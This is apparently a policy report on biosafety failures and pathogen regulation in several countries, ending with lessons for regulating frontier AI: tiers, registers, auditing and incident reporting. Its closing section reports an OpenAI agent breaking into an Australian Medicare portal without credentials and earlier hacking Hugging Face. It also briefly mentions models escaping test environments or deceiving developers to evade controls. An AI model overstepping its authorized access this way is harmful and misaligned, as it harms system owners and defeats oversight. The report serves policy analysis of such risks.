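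In response, the government introduced a costly requirement in 2017 to validate killing procedures, and that November the program added "inactivation failure" to its reporting form. A new edition of the biosafety manual in 2020 included an appendix on inactivation, with advice on tracking where killed samples go.

### The 2019 suspension at Fort Detrick

In July 2019 CDC ordered the Army institute where Ivins had worked to stop its research on select agents, then suspended its registration. A flood in May 2018 had wrecked the steam plant that sterilized the laboratories' wastewater, and the institute had switched to a chemical system that required new procedures. Inspectors who visited in June 2019 found that the system did not meet the required standard, that staff did not always follow containment procedures, and that some had not kept up their training.

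The institute said that no pathogen had escaped. It resumed some of its work in November 2019 and the rest in the spring of 2020. CDC declined to publish the details, citing national security, so outsiders could not judge whether the faults justified closing one of the country's main biodefense laboratories for months. The suspension still shows that the program was willing to stop work at a powerful federal institution before anyone was hurt.

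### Causes and how they came to light

The seven cases differ in cause and in how long they went unnoticed.

| Case | Main cause | Time until someone noticed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Insider with clearance, if the FBI is right | About two weeks | Doctors |
| Texas A&M, 2006 | Concealment | About a year | Campaign group |
| CDC anthrax, 2014 | Unverified killing procedure | About a week | Laboratory worker |
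| CDC bird flu, 2014 | Contaminated sample, then slow internal reporting | Weeks to months | Receiving laboratory |
| Smallpox vials, 2014 | Poor inventory | About 60 years | Employee clearing a room |
| Dugway, 2015 | Unverified killing procedure | Up to 12 years | Customer |
| Fort Detrick, 2019 | Damaged plant and lax procedures | About a year | Federal inspectors |

Recipients uncovered two of the longer-running problems because they had a practical reason to examine closely what they had received. The program's own reporting system depends mostly on the laboratory that made the mistake, which may not know about it or may not want to report it.

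Fort Detrick's steam plant was old, but Rhodes also described a power outage at a BSL-4 laboratory that CDC had recently built in Atlanta. GAO concluded in 2009 that institutions had failed to fund maintenance or check whether their buildings still worked as intended. Many of the laboratories built in the boom after 2001 are now about 20 years old, so these problems are likely to become more common.

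Case studies like these show how containment fails but not how often. All seven failures made the news, and the set leaves out similar mistakes that nobody noticed. When GAO searched for cases of incompletely killed pathogens, it more than doubled the program's count. Investigators also rarely visit laboratories with clean records to check for the same faults. If most laboratories that killed anthrax before 2015 tested their batches as Dugway did, then Dugway's procedure explains how live bacteria got out but not why the problem was discovered there.

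Audits fill part of this gap, because auditors visit institutions that have not had a publicized accident. The HHS inspector general reported in 2004 that weak physical security at all 11 universities it had reviewed left select agents vulnerable to theft or loss. A second report, in 2006, found that 11 of 15 universities did not fully comply with the new rules. Common faults included incomplete records of inventory and access. The audits used different standards, so they do not show that compliance improved, but they do show that universities commonly broke some part of the rules in the first years. Few of those breaches can have led to accidents.

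### Whether inspections look in the right place

Most of the laboratories that failed were registered and in good standing. As late as 2007, the program was not required to inspect laboratories, although it aimed to inspect each one once per three-year registration. If it met that goal at Dugway, inspectors visited about four times while the live shipments continued.

Inspectors could have found nothing wrong on any of their visits to Dugway. The program told GAO that laboratories, not inspectors, are responsible for verifying that their procedures work. An inspector would have checked that Dugway had a written procedure and properly trained staff, but not whether the anthrax was dead.

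GAO's 2017 investigation, its fullest study of the program, drew on interviews with laboratories and officials and on a two-day meeting of 18 experts. Many of the experts thought inspectors spent too much time counting vials, which they thought did little to prevent theft. Laboratory staff complained about time spent matching nicknames to registered names, such as "Rob" to "Robert." But the recent high-profile incidents had involved safety rather than security.

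Officials at the Department of Agriculture defended the emphasis on security. They said that Congress had created the program in response to terrorism and that laboratories were better placed than regulators to choose their own safety practices. They also said that security is easier to inspect, because an inspector can see whether a door has a lock but can't easily tell in a few days whether people work safely when no inspector is watching.

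The last point is probably the real obstacle. Inspectors tend to focus on what they can check, and a laboratory that wants to pass will focus on the same things. But some tests of safety are easy to inspect. An inspector could ask for results showing that a procedure for killing pathogens works, or send a few supposedly dead samples to an independent laboratory. That would have had a good chance of exposing Dugway's problem years earlier.

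Even on security, approval did not guarantee strong protection. A 2008 GAO review of perimeter security at the country's five BSL-4 laboratories found that two lacked key controls, although CDC had approved both for the program. The other three had all or nearly all of the controls because the agencies that owned or controlled them imposed extra requirements.

Staff shortages also weakened oversight. In 2016 CDC took between 4 and 224 business days to issue an inspection report, and 27 percent of reports missed the 30-day target, so a laboratory with a dangerous fault could wait months for the formal findings. One laboratory told GAO it lost a grant because the program took more than a year to approve a registration change. At the Department of Agriculture, a security specialist had to inspect ventilation systems. Most laboratories nevertheless said that inspectors knew their work and that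 the reports were generally fair, which suggests that the program's main problem was what it asked inspectors to look at.

### A regulator that inspects its own parent

CDC and the Department of Agriculture each house part of the program and run laboratories that it regulates. GAO concluded in 2017 that the program was therefore not independent, though the agencies had taken some precautions. In 2003 CDC moved its half of the program into an office with no registered laboratories. Under a 2012 agreement, the Department of Agriculture leads inspections of CDC's laboratories, and CDC has led inspections of the department's laboratories since 2015.

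The precautions were weak in practice. The department led at least three inspections of its own laboratories in 2015 after agreeing to leave them to CDC. Officials said they had overlooked the change. CDC inspectors still took part in inspections of CDC laboratories because they knew more about human pathogens. Program officials saw advantages in staying inside the two agencies, including quick access to scientists and extra money in an emergency. The program would lose some of that help if it moved out.

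GAO's evidence that the arrangement led to lenient treatment is mixed. Only one of the 10 registrations that the program suspended or revoked between 2003 and 2016 belonged to a federal laboratory, but that is close to the federal share of registered entities with BSL-3 space in 2016 (29 of 221, or 13 percent). Representative Griffith said at the 2017 hearing that the program had referred CDC for violations more often than any other entity, which does not suggest that the program was protecting its parent agency.

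The penalties that followed are stronger evidence of unequal treatment. According to GAO, the program did not refer two 2014 incidents in which HHS laboratories failed to kill pathogens completely, although it had referred other laboratories for the same kind of mistake. No federal laboratory had ever paid a civil fine. The HHS inspector general argued that such a fine would only move money within the government and that corrective action plans work better. Both arguments are reasonable, but they mean a university could pay a large fine for a violation that would cost a federal laboratory nothing. The main penalty left for federal laboratories is suspension, which is so disruptive that regulators may hesitate to use it.

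### What the agencies changed

GAO made 11 recommendations in 2017, and both departments accepted all of them. GAO has since marked every one as implemented.

| What GAO asked for | What the program did |
|---|---|
| Document who the Department of Agriculture's program director reports to | Adopted a written procedure in April 2018 |
| Stop each agency from leading inspections of its own laboratories | Adopted a joint procedure in December 2017, with checks before and after each inspection |
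| Assess the risks of the program's structure | Commissioned an outside review, completed in March 2019, which made eight recommendations |
| Direct inspections at the riskiest activities | Began scheduling by a risk score for each institution by September 2020 |
| Share more lessons with laboratories | Agreed in May 2018 to publish common faults, equipment failures and good practices |
| Plan staffing and training jointly | Assessed staffing needs and created joint training courses by September 2020 |

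The change to inspections falls short of what GAO asked for, which was for the program to identify the laboratory activities that carry the most risk. The program instead scores each institution by its size, the agents it holds and its past violations. Under this system, inspectors would visit Dugway more often because it held anthrax in quantity, but the score would give them no reason to examine how it killed the bacteria. The score would also miss a well-run laboratory that had started a risky new line of work. The program remains inside the two agencies, so its independence depends on procedures that officials have overlooked before.

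In response to GAO's 2016 review, the program also adopted written criteria in September 2017 for when to refer a violation. A separate GAO review in 2016 had urged the Department of Agriculture to require its laboratories to report incidents to senior officials, which CDC's influenza laboratory had failed to do in 2014. The department updated its policy in September 2020.

Griffith described the usual cycle as an incident, a hearing, outrage and short-term reform. The changes since 2017 have lasted longer, but agencies have mostly recorded whether they made the changes, not whether the changes worked. By March 2018 the Defense Department had implemented 18 recommendations prompted by the Dugway shipments and was working on 17 more. GAO advised it to measure the effect of each one, including any unintended consequences.

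## How other countries regulate the same work

The United States keeps a list of dangerous pathogens and regulates whoever holds them. Germany instead licenses qualified scientists, and Canada licenses facilities that handle almost any microbe that makes people ill. France also uses a list, but with broader definitions and heavy penalties. Britain changed its regulator after a virus escaped from a research site in 2007. It is hard to say which approach is safest because, among Germany, Canada, France and Britain, only Canada appears to publish a detailed yearly count of laboratory exposures.

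### Licensing people, facilities and pathogens

Germany had anthrax hoaxes in 2001 but passed no new biosecurity law in response. According to Morse, American officials treated bioterrorism as a security problem, while German officials saw it as part of the wider problem of infectious disease and relied on their existing safety laws. The oldest of these, the Reich Epidemic Act of 1900, required scientists working with dangerous pathogens to have certain educational qualifications and a state license. Later laws covered genetic engineering, workplace safety, and diseases of people, animals and plants.

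German officials ask whether an applicant is competent, whereas the FBI looks for a criminal record or links to terrorism. Neither check would have excluded an expert like Ivins. A licensing rule might have stopped Harris, since his supplier could have asked to see the license. A general law also covers new pathogens without anyone having to amend a list. HHS did not list the SARS coronavirus until nine years after the epidemic ended. Morse gives no German accident figures, so his comparison covers only the laws.

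Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009), which took full effect in December 2015, requires a facility license for any work with pathogens in risk group 2 or above. Risk groups run from 1, for microbes that rarely cause disease, to 4, for viruses such as Ebola. Group 2 includes common bacteria such as *Staphylococcus aureus*. The law applies to universities, hospitals, companies and people who experiment at home, so it covers private work that American funding rules do not.

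Workers in Canada must tell the license holder about any suspected release, infection or missing pathogen, and the license holder must tell the government "without delay". Prosecutors cannot use that information against the person who gave it unless the person lied or showed "wanton or reckless disregard" for others' safety. American institutions requested similar protection when the HHS inspector general surveyed them, although Canada's covers only criminal cases.

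Canada made its reporting duty stricter in March 2026. Previously, the Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2015) required license holders to report a possible infection only when they had "reason to believe" that an incident might have caused disease. They must now report when they have "reasonable grounds to suspect" it. Officials lowered the threshold to prevent underreporting, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Government of Canada strengthens oversight and security* (2026).

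France regulates a list of microorganisms and toxins, and breaking the rules can bring five to seven years in prison and fines of €375,000 to €750,000. Pierre Goossens, who worked on anthrax at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, explains what the rules cover in *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur*. Any sample that may contain more than 500 base pairs of anthrax DNA, about a ten-thousandth of the bacterium's genome, counts as a controlled agent. The laboratory must declare it, track it and keep it in a restricted area. Regulators first set this limit for the ricin gene, then applied it to everything on the list.

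In 2007, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), was responsible for human pathogens, and the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) licensed work with animal pathogens. A 2001 anti-terrorism law requires institutions to notify the government if they hold listed agents, and lets the police ask who has access and how the site is protected.

### GAO's comparison of ten governments

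For GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), published that February, auditors spent two years comparing American guidance with that of ten members of the G20, a group of major economies. They began with the American biosafety manual and drew from it ten "key components", or steps that a laboratory should take:

1. assess the risks before a project starts;
2. run a biosafety program to prevent exposures and accidental releases;
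3. run a biosecurity program to prevent theft and misuse, including staff vetting;
4. provide occupational health care;
5. plan for emergencies and incidents;
6. set institutional policies on compliance and sensitive information;
7. have experts or a committee review research;
8. train staff;
9. keep track of the inventory;
10. control the transport of materials.

Eight experts checked the list. The auditors then gathered each government's public laws and guidelines, asked its officials whether anything was missing, and judged how closely the wording matched each component.

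| | Comparable | Somewhat comparable | Not comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| European Union | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| China | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| India | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Mexico | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Australia | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| South Africa | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| African Union | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Japan | 0 | 0 | 10 |

American rules for nine of the components add precautions for select agents and for research that others could misuse. Canada's documents matched seven of these nine, and Australia's and China's each matched six. The auditors found no Canadian requirement to review biosafety plans every year or test them with drills, and no Chinese requirement to vet each person with access. They noted that some governments may keep such documents secret.

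Japan has a zero in GAO's comparison because GAO left out documents that covered only some kinds of research, and Japan's main containment rules apply to genetically modified organisms. Japanese officials said that research institutes generally take those rules into account for other microbes too, and GAO found biosafety guides published by two universities. Britain's two missing components, biosecurity and inventory, may have a similar explanation, since its 2001 law covers only listed agents. GAO used only European Union documents for France and Germany, so the comparison leaves out what is distinctive about their national systems.

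Even a perfect match would be weak evidence of safety. GAO did not examine whether any government enforced its rules or whether laboratories followed them, and it did not judge which approach was better. The United States would score ten out of ten because the scale comes from American documents, yet Dugway shipped live anthrax for 12 years when much of this guidance was already in place. The scale also gives advice the same credit as binding law.

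Other international rankings have the same weakness. Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026), in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, cite an index by the Global BioLabs project that gives both the United States and France 18 out of 18 for biosecurity. They point out that where oversight is weak, it is hard to tell whether individual laboratories comply with the guidelines. To test whether higher scores go with fewer accidents, researchers would need comparable accident rates from many countries, and these don't exist.

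### The escape from Pirbright

On August 3, 2007, officials confirmed foot-and-mouth disease, which infects cattle, sheep and pigs, on a farm in Surrey, in southern England. The virus was a strain isolated in 1967. According to Garbuglia and colleagues, it no longer circulated anywhere, but manufacturers still used it to make vaccines. This pointed to the nearby Pirbright site, where the government's Institute for Animal Health worked with the strain alongside two companies, Merial and Stabilitech. By early September the outbreak had led to the slaughter of hundreds of animals and strict limits on moving livestock, The Independent reported in *Government lab blamed for foot-and-mouth*.

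The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) reported in *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007) that wastewater containing live virus had probably entered the site's drains. Merial had treated its waste, as it was obliged to, before sending it through a pipe to the institute's plant for final treatment. Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007) reports that tree roots had broken the pipe. July floods then probably brought the virus to the surface, according to Raleigh's *Foot & Mouth outbreak linked to process failings*. HSE thought the virus likely came from Merial but could not be certain which laboratory was responsible.

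British regulators had classed the foot-and-mouth virus as category 4, their highest for animal pathogens. The strict grade did not help because the weak point was the pipes between two organizations. Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth* reports that people had worried about the pipes for several years but nobody had repaired them, possibly for lack of money. Spratt (2007), who led a separate independent review, called the inspection and record-keeping "complacent". The flood at Fort Detrick 11 years later also exposed a weakness in an aging wastewater system. GAO's summary of its ten components mentions building design but not upkeep.

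The accident put biosecurity at the top of the political agenda, according to the *Sixth Report* of Parliament's Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills. Defra had both regulated the institute and been one of its main customers. A review led by Bill Callaghan, a former head of the safety regulator, recommended a single set of rules for human and animal pathogens, and HSE took over the inspections from Defra. Britain separated the regulator from the laboratories it inspects, which the United States has not done. A single escape can't provide an accident rate to compare with the years after the reform.

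### What Canada's incident reports show

Canada's count begins in 2016. The table combines figures from *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) for 2016 to 2022, *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025), and *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025). All of these researchers work for the agency that runs the system.

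| | Confirmed exposure incidents | Incidents per 1,000 licenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 43 | 51.5 |
| 2017 | 42 | 46.4 |
| 2018 | 93 | 94.4 |
| 2019 | 61 | 61.2 |
| 2020 | 39 | 39.0 |
| 2021 | 44 | 42.8 |
| 2022 | 39 | 37.2 |
| 2023 | 63 | 61.5 |
| 2024 | 71 | 67.5 |

The 71 incidents in 2024 affected 132 people, three of whom had a confirmed or suspected infection. The rate was 22 percent above the average for 2016 to 2023, but chance could explain the difference. Tran and colleagues suggest that the rate rose because laboratories returned to normal work after the COVID-19 pandemic and became more familiar with reporting, which the agency had promoted through webinars, courses and inspections. The 2018 peak is harder to explain. The agency added questions to its reporting form that March, but the rate fell the next year with the same form in use.

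Although the law requires reporting "without delay", the median report in 2024 arrived five days after the incident. As in American hospitals, many exposures happened when staff handled cultures on an open bench without knowing they contained a dangerous pathogen. From 2016 to 2023, academic laboratories averaged 107 incidents per 1,000 licenses, and companies averaged 11.5. Companies may be safer or do more routine work, but they may also report less. Tran and colleagues say nobody can estimate how much goes unreported.

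A later study, *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026), counted people rather than incidents and found that 1,058 were affected from 2016 to 2024. Of these, 36 had a confirmed or suspected infection, or blood tests that showed one. Nobody knew how the pathogen had reached the person in 11 of those 36 cases (31 percent), compared with 10 percent of cases in which the person stayed well. Only 11 percent of those infected had received preventive drugs within a week, compared with 30 percent of the others. This suggests that some infections came from accidents that nobody noticed until the person fell ill. The agency does not collect the number of workers or their hours, so the study can't estimate the risk of infection.

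### Can the Canadian and American figures be compared?

Incident rates per institution are hard to compare between the United States and Canada. Registered entities in the United States reported 83 releases in 2024, or 361 per 1,000 entities, more than five times the Canadian rate. But about half of those releases probably exposed nobody, while Canada counts only confirmed exposures. And 93 percent of Canada's 1,052 licenses are for risk group 2, so most cover work with less dangerous microbes than American registration does.

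A fairer comparison uses only the most dangerous agents and includes hospitals. Canada's category of "security-sensitive" agents, which someone could use as weapons, resembles the American list. Eighteen of the 75 known agents involved in Canada's 2024 incidents were in this category, or about 0.44 incidents per million Canadians if each agent represents one incident. In the same year, American laboratories of all kinds reported 231 releases that may have exposed someone, or 0.68 per million Americans. The American rate is about one and a half times as high, but because 18 is a small count, Canada's underlying average could be anywhere from 11 to 28 incidents a year. At 28, Canada's rate would match the American one.

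The Canadian and American lists are not identical, and population is a crude substitute for the amount of laboratory work. Canada's count also leaves out exposures to unprocessed samples such as blood, and incidents in facilities that don't need a license. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Voluntary Incident Reporting* mentions 213 voluntary reports of such incidents, which would raise the Canadian figure by an unknown amount. The comparison will be less reliable from 2025, when *Brucella melitensis*, which accounted for six of Canada's 18 security-sensitive agents in 2024, left the American list. Tran and colleagues consider international comparison limited because similar national systems are lacking elsewhere. Present figures show no clear difference in safety between the two countries.

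Canadian and American records are more alike on theft. Canada received one report of a stolen pathogen from 2018 to 2022, after a student threatened to take one, and officials found that nothing had been stolen. The records differ much more on pathogens that a laboratory did not know it had or was not licensed to hold. Based on Balbontin and colleagues' figures, Canadian laboratories reported roughly 150 to 200 cases of accidental possession or production in those five years, while CDC knew of at least 100 discoveries of unregistered select agents in 21 years. Most of the gap probably comes from Canada's much broader definition, which covers common pathogens and microbes that a laboratory grows by accident. But Canadian law also states that people who accidentally produce a pathogen do not break the licensing rules if they promptly report it and dispose of it or transfer it properly. American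 institutions have no similar written assurance about old samples.

### Anthrax research under the French rules

The Institut Pasteur ended its anthrax research in 2015, after almost 120 years of association with the disease. According to Goossens, many French laboratories did not want to take on the tracking and surveillance that came with the permit rules, and some of the country's collections of microbes were destroyed. Waiting for authorization could also delay the arrival of a strain or the test of a treatment, which he considers dangerous in an emergency. Under the early rules, any molecule purified from the anthrax bacterium could count as a controlled agent, even one found in every living cell, until regulators made the wording more precise.

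His laboratory spent almost 15 years on a human anthrax vaccine that combined killed spores with other parts of the bacterium, and it protected mice well. Because the 500-base-pair rule would make this work difficult in France, he now suggests making the spores from a close relative of the anthrax bacterium or developing such a vaccine elsewhere in Europe.

This is one scientist's testimony, which he calls a "personal point of view" and sometimes subjective. He reports colleagues' feelings from informal conversations and does not count lost collections, abandoned projects or months of delay. He also regards the regulations as necessary. His account is good evidence of how the rules could obstruct research, but it does not show how much they did.

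Goossens also does not say that the rules caused the 2015 closure, which he attributes only to a decision by the institute. Other pressures grew over the same period, including new requirements on animal research, high-containment laboratories and genetically modified organisms, and a shift toward projects lasting two or three years. The laboratory had also continued for about a decade after the French permit rules began. Comparing French papers on the anthrax bacterium with those on its unlisted relatives, before and after each rule change, could help separate these possible causes.

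## What an AI containment regime should copy or avoid

Rules for frontier AI already borrow from laboratory biosafety. In September 2023, Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels based on biosafety levels. More capable models would need stricter safeguards, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place before a model reached the next level. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, frameworks like this one have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

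Experience with the pathogen rules gives good reasons to copy some of their features, such as a register of who holds dangerous material and incident reports that include a denominator, so that rates can be calculated. It also gives good reasons to avoid others, above all rules that cover only publicly funded work. The evidence for most features is moderate or weak, because hardly anyone measured what the pathogen rules achieved.

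### The arrangements at the end of 2026

Anthropic has since moved away from the biosafety model. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, uses the levels only to describe safeguards already in place. The company found a specific list of controls "overly rigid" for future models and now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. It asks for this argument at four capability thresholds, including the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making chemical or biological weapons and the ability to replace all of the company's own researchers and research engineers. Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not unconditionally promise to do the latter alone.

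The main federal arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with the Trump administration's term for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" and refers only vaguely to future laws. The president called it "morally binding".

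The accord had no dates until December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the same day. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

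Anthropic has also commissioned an outside safety organization to examine how its models behave (Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). The company promises in its policy to publish a risk report every three to six months. Outside reviewers of these reports must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they find, including criticism of the company.

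Two laws require AI developers to report incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

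### Tiers, lists and thresholds

Moderate evidence supports sorting AI models by risk, as the pathogen rules do with agents. A single list of more than 80 pathogens and toxins spread regulators' attention thinly, and the extra Tier 1 duties did not visibly lead institutions to give up the most dangerous agents. But nobody has shown that Tier 1 laboratories became safer, and much of the recorded harm happened outside the regulated tiers. Hospitals and other unregistered laboratories produced 70 percent of the releases in 2024, and the Chicago researcher died from a strain that regulators had excluded from the list.

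The AI counterpart of that strain would be a model that falls below every threshold but has powerful tools, passwords or a very large number of users. A tier should therefore depend on what a model can reach as well as what it can do. One of Anthropic's thresholds already applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets but only a moderate capacity for acting on their own.

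Regulators must also choose between listing dangerous items by name and defining them by what they can do. A fixed list is clear but slow to change. The SARS virus joined the select agent list nine years after its epidemic ended, and a common soil fungus stayed on the list for about nine years. A definition based on what items can do adapts faster but is harder to apply. For example, the 2025 order on gain-of-function research covered tuberculosis studies that reviewers had judged safe.

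Anthropic has had similar trouble with capability thresholds. It revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its policy change log that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of this threshold, and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. A company judging its own model has a commercial reason to conclude that the model is below the threshold.

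A workable compromise is to use a crude number to decide which developers are covered and expert judgment to decide what they must do. California applies its law to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that a regulator can check without predicting what the model will do. The number will go out of date as methods improve, so the law should set a date for revising it. The pathogen evidence for this compromise is moderate, because it shows the faults of using either method alone but includes no regime that combined them.

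Vague safeguard rules led select agent laboratories to overbuild their security and, after 2017, to spend heavily on validating their procedures for killing pathogens. Anthropic prefers a "strong argument" to a list of requirements, which could create the same uncertainty, and it concedes in its policy that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by publishing examples of arguments it has accepted and rejected, while still letting developers choose their methods.

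Federal practice in 2026 has gone the other way. An executive order of June 2 asks companies for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The government showed the framework for these reviews to several large companies but did not publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics feared officials were quietly deciding who would get a head start. On September 9 a group of advocates was still asking for the framework's release, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Parts of such a document may need to be secret, but a small developer cannot prepare for a test whose terms only its larger competitors have seen. Few institutions have joined the select agent program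 since 2015, though nobody knows how much the rules themselves have deterred newcomers.

### Who holds the models and who may touch them

The register is the part of the licensing system with the strongest case for copying. After the anthrax letters, CDC could not give the FBI a full list of the laboratories that held the bacterium. A register of frontier AI would record who is training models above the threshold, where they keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and who else has a copy. It would cost little because there are few developers. It would also be incomplete, since people have found unregistered select agents at least 100 times since 2003, but a government that knows of most holders can warn and question them.

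Counting copies of model weights would be of little use, because someone can copy them and leave the original unchanged. The National Research Council's advice to track access instead of vials therefore applies even more strongly to AI. In 2024 Anthropic planned to require more than one person to approve access to weights, to make that access temporary, and to plant fake weights that would expose an intruder.

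An AI containment regime should be cautious about copying licensing's requirement for prior approval. Extra training, inspections and paperwork had little measurable effect on the output of the University of California's chemists, while pathogen researchers, who also had to wait for clearances and approvals, reported much larger losses. An AI company may change its training methods weekly, so a regulator that had to approve each change would either delay the work or approve changes without reviewing them. It would be better for the regulator to approve the developer's safeguards and require a new approval only when a model crosses a threshold. The evidence for this is moderate because it comes from comparing two quite different fields.

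An AI containment regime should not rely much on one-off background checks. The FBI refuses about 0.4 percent of the people it checks for select agent work, and its check would probably not have stopped Bruce Ivins. The checks are cheap enough to keep, but continuing review of the people with the most access would better address a case like his. The evidence against relying on a single check is fairly strong, but the evidence for continuing review is weak because GAO found in 2009 that nobody had evaluated the programs that did it.

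Anthropic's policies show how hard it is to guard against insiders. In May 2025 it decided that its level 3 security standard did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. It reasoned that the danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting unguarded access to a model, and that the few employees able to steal one added little risk. That is a fair argument about amateur weapon-makers, but if the FBI is right, a single insider with access to a dangerous pathogen carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. For its highest threshold, Anthropic now recommends safeguards that hold even against malicious employees with the most access, including the chief executive. It also plans to search its development logs for worrying behavior by insiders, including its AI systems.

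### Inspectors and auditors

Federal inspectors uncovered only one of the seven major containment failures since 2001. At Dugway, they would have checked the written procedure for killing anthrax, but not whether the bacteria were dead. AI auditors should test the result, for example by trying to get a model out of its test environment, or by staging a breach to see whether the company's monitoring catches it. The evidence for this lesson is strong by the standards of the field, because GAO found the same gap between procedure and result at many laboratories.

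Anthropic's policy would repeat part of the mistake. Under it, the company commissions a yearly outside review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Separate reviewers may judge the substance of the company's risk reports, but the policy guarantees this only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. An independent trust that helps oversee the company can also request such a review. The White House accord does not yet specify what auditors must examine.

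Britain's independent inspections are worth copying. Britain moved inspections away from the department that both regulated the Pirbright laboratory and was its customer. In the United States, the CDC and the Department of Agriculture still regulate their own laboratories, and no federal laboratory had paid a fine by 2017. It is not known whether independence reduces accidents, because Britain's single escape is too little data to compare accident rates. Under the accord, each AI company hires its own auditor. Anthropic bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and says they should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. These rules are sensible, but the company still selects the reviewers, with the trust's approval.

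Pollution control provides better evidence on who should pay auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its auditor. For a random group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less. An AI regulator could likewise assign auditors and pay them from a fee collected from every developer. Assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because few people can audit frontier models, and many of them have worked for the developers.

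### Reporting, and the Medicare breach

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It made the server run its instructions without an account or password. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it reached individual patients' records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). The government agency that runs the portal learned of the breach 84 days after it happened. The dates in the table come from *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post that compiles press reports and OpenAI's account.

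| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI noticed it | June 18 to mid-August | About 8 weeks | Monitoring agents while they work |
| OpenAI noticed until it told the agency | Mid-August to September 10 | Nearly 4 weeks | A short deadline for a first notice |
| Notice until the agency asked OpenAI for details | September 10 to 22 | 12 days | A staffed contact point |

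About two-thirds of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. It found the breach only because it reviewed earlier activity after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. A reporting duty could not have shortened that delay, because an organization cannot report a failure it has not noticed. The same was true of some of the worst laboratory failures, including the Dugway shipments.

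A reporting duty could have shortened the second stage. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. The select agent rules address this kind of delay by requiring a brief notice at once and the full form within seven days. Under the same system, Australia would have heard in mid-August. In the third stage, the company's email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency took five days to tell Australia's cyber-intelligence service and 12 to contact OpenAI, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays within the government. AI companies need to know whom to contact in every country their models might reach.

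California's law would probably not have required a report even if the portal had been in California. It counts an incident only if someone is killed or injured, if a catastrophic risk causes harm, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The definition in the select agent rules is better for learning from near misses, because it covers any escape past the primary barriers and any exposure, whether or not harm follows. An equivalent AI definition would cover any case in which a model gets into a system that nobody authorized it to use. There is good evidence for copying the select agent definition, since nearly everything known about laboratory accidents comes from events that hurt nobody.

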